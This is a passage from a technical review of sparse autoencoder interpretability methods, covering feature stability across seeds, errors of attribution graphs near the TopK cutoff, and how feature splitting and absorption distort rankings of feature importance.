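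Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found the opposite relation between importance and stability in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Stable features carried most of the signal that matters for prediction, while unstable ones had little individual effect. The results are compatible if massive activations distort only the very top of the ranking, as the weak positive correlation over the whole dictionary suggests.

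### Features close to the cutoff

Researchers also rank the connections between features in different layers. An attribution graph uses derivatives from the unchanged model to estimate how changing one feature would alter each feature in a later layer. This estimate relies on the assumption that the same features stay active. Li (2026) tested that assumption on small Pythia models in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*.

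Suppose TopK keeps two features at the later layer, and the three highest scores are 1.00, 0.52 and 0.50. If an intervention lowers the second score to 0.49, the third feature replaces the second. The second feature's activation falls from 0.52 to 0, and the third's rises from 0 to 0.50. The graph predicts a drop of 0.03 in the second feature and no change in the third, so it misses nearly all of the change. Li defines a feature's margin as the distance between its score and the point where it would enter or leave the selection.

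In five public pairs of autoencoders, zeroing one feature changed which features TopK selected at the next layer in 74–89% of cases. The features that entered or left the selection accounted for most of the change in activations. Li's alternative, the margin graph, adds the predicted change to every score and applies TopK again. In the main pair, this reduced the median error from the standard graph's 0.739 to 0.121, where 1 is the error from predicting no change. Activations don't jump in this way in autoencoders that keep every positive score, and the standard graph's error for those was only 0.075.

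Yet the margin graph was worse at predicting what the model would do. On a task about matching verbs to their subjects, its average error was 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. Li traces this to the part of the activation that the autoencoder doesn't rebuild. When features swap places, the rebuilt activation moves more than the real one, and a change in the unrebuilt part cancels the excess. Many of the swaps therefore change how the autoencoder describes the activation but change little in the model itself. The test covers one task in a 70-million-parameter model, but it suggests that a feature near the cutoff can gain or lose a high rank for reasons that have little to do with the model's behavior.

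Some of the disagreement between seeds also comes from features close to the activation cutoff. Li rewrote one seed's graph using combinations of another seed's features, which reproduced 85% of the graph (measured by squared size). Using only the other seed's active features reduced this to 47%. Restoring the 10% of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of that drop.

### Correlated predictors that the dictionary creates

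Researchers choose how many features an autoencoder has, and that choice affects how the features overlap, whereas an analyst running a regression usually has to accept the correlations in the data. In a larger dictionary, one general feature may split into several specific ones. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that becomes separate features for commas, periods and question marks. It also cites a finding that when researchers doubled the size of a dictionary, only a third of the features in the larger one represented new concepts.

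Splitting a feature can change the ranking even though the model stays the same. Suppose a feature for harmful requests adds 0.9 to the logit gap on every harmful prompt, and a feature for formal tone adds 0.5. The harm feature ranks first. In a larger dictionary, it splits into features for violence, theft and drugs, each active on a third of the prompts. Each then has an average ablation score of 0.3, so formal tone ranks first. As with Cho and Joseph's identical predictors, adding more versions of a signal shrinks the score of each. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the model's behavior may depend on the general category, which no feature represents after splitting.

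In a related problem, absorption, the general feature remains but fails to activate on some inputs where it applies. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) works through a case with two concepts, where the second occurs only when the first does. Let the first be harm, with direction $w_1$, and the second be weapons, with direction $w_2$. A faithful dictionary needs two active features for a request about weapons. The autoencoder can use just one by learning a weapons feature with direction $w_1 + w_2$ and keeping the harm feature inactive on those requests.

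If harm adds 1 to the logit gap, weapons as such add nothing, and half of the harmful prompts concern weapons, a faithful dictionary gives the harm feature a score of 1 and the weapons feature a score of 0. With absorption, both score 0.5. This resembles the credit that LMG gives to a predictor with a zero coefficient, except that the dictionary has combined the irrelevant and relevant concepts into a single predictor. A dictionary that is too small causes the opposite problem, called hedging, in which one feature merges several correlated concepts.

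Four of the ten strongest features in Wang and colleagues' study relate to sarcasm, and they may be one concept split across several features. Their directions were more similar to each other than those of random features, but not identical. If they do represent one concept, ranking them separately understates how much sarcasm matters to emergent misalignment.

One remedy is to change the training. *C$^{2}$R* (2026) treats splitting and absorption as a single problem, in which one concept's activation leaks into several features, and adds a penalty for it. Another remedy is to score groups of features, which fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable features span much the same subspaces across seeds. Verdinelli and Wasserman build groups by adding the most correlated predictor at each step. This method would not find split features, because a comma feature and a period feature,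 for example, never fire on the same token. Comparing the features' directions, as Wang and colleagues did for sarcasm, is more likely to find them.
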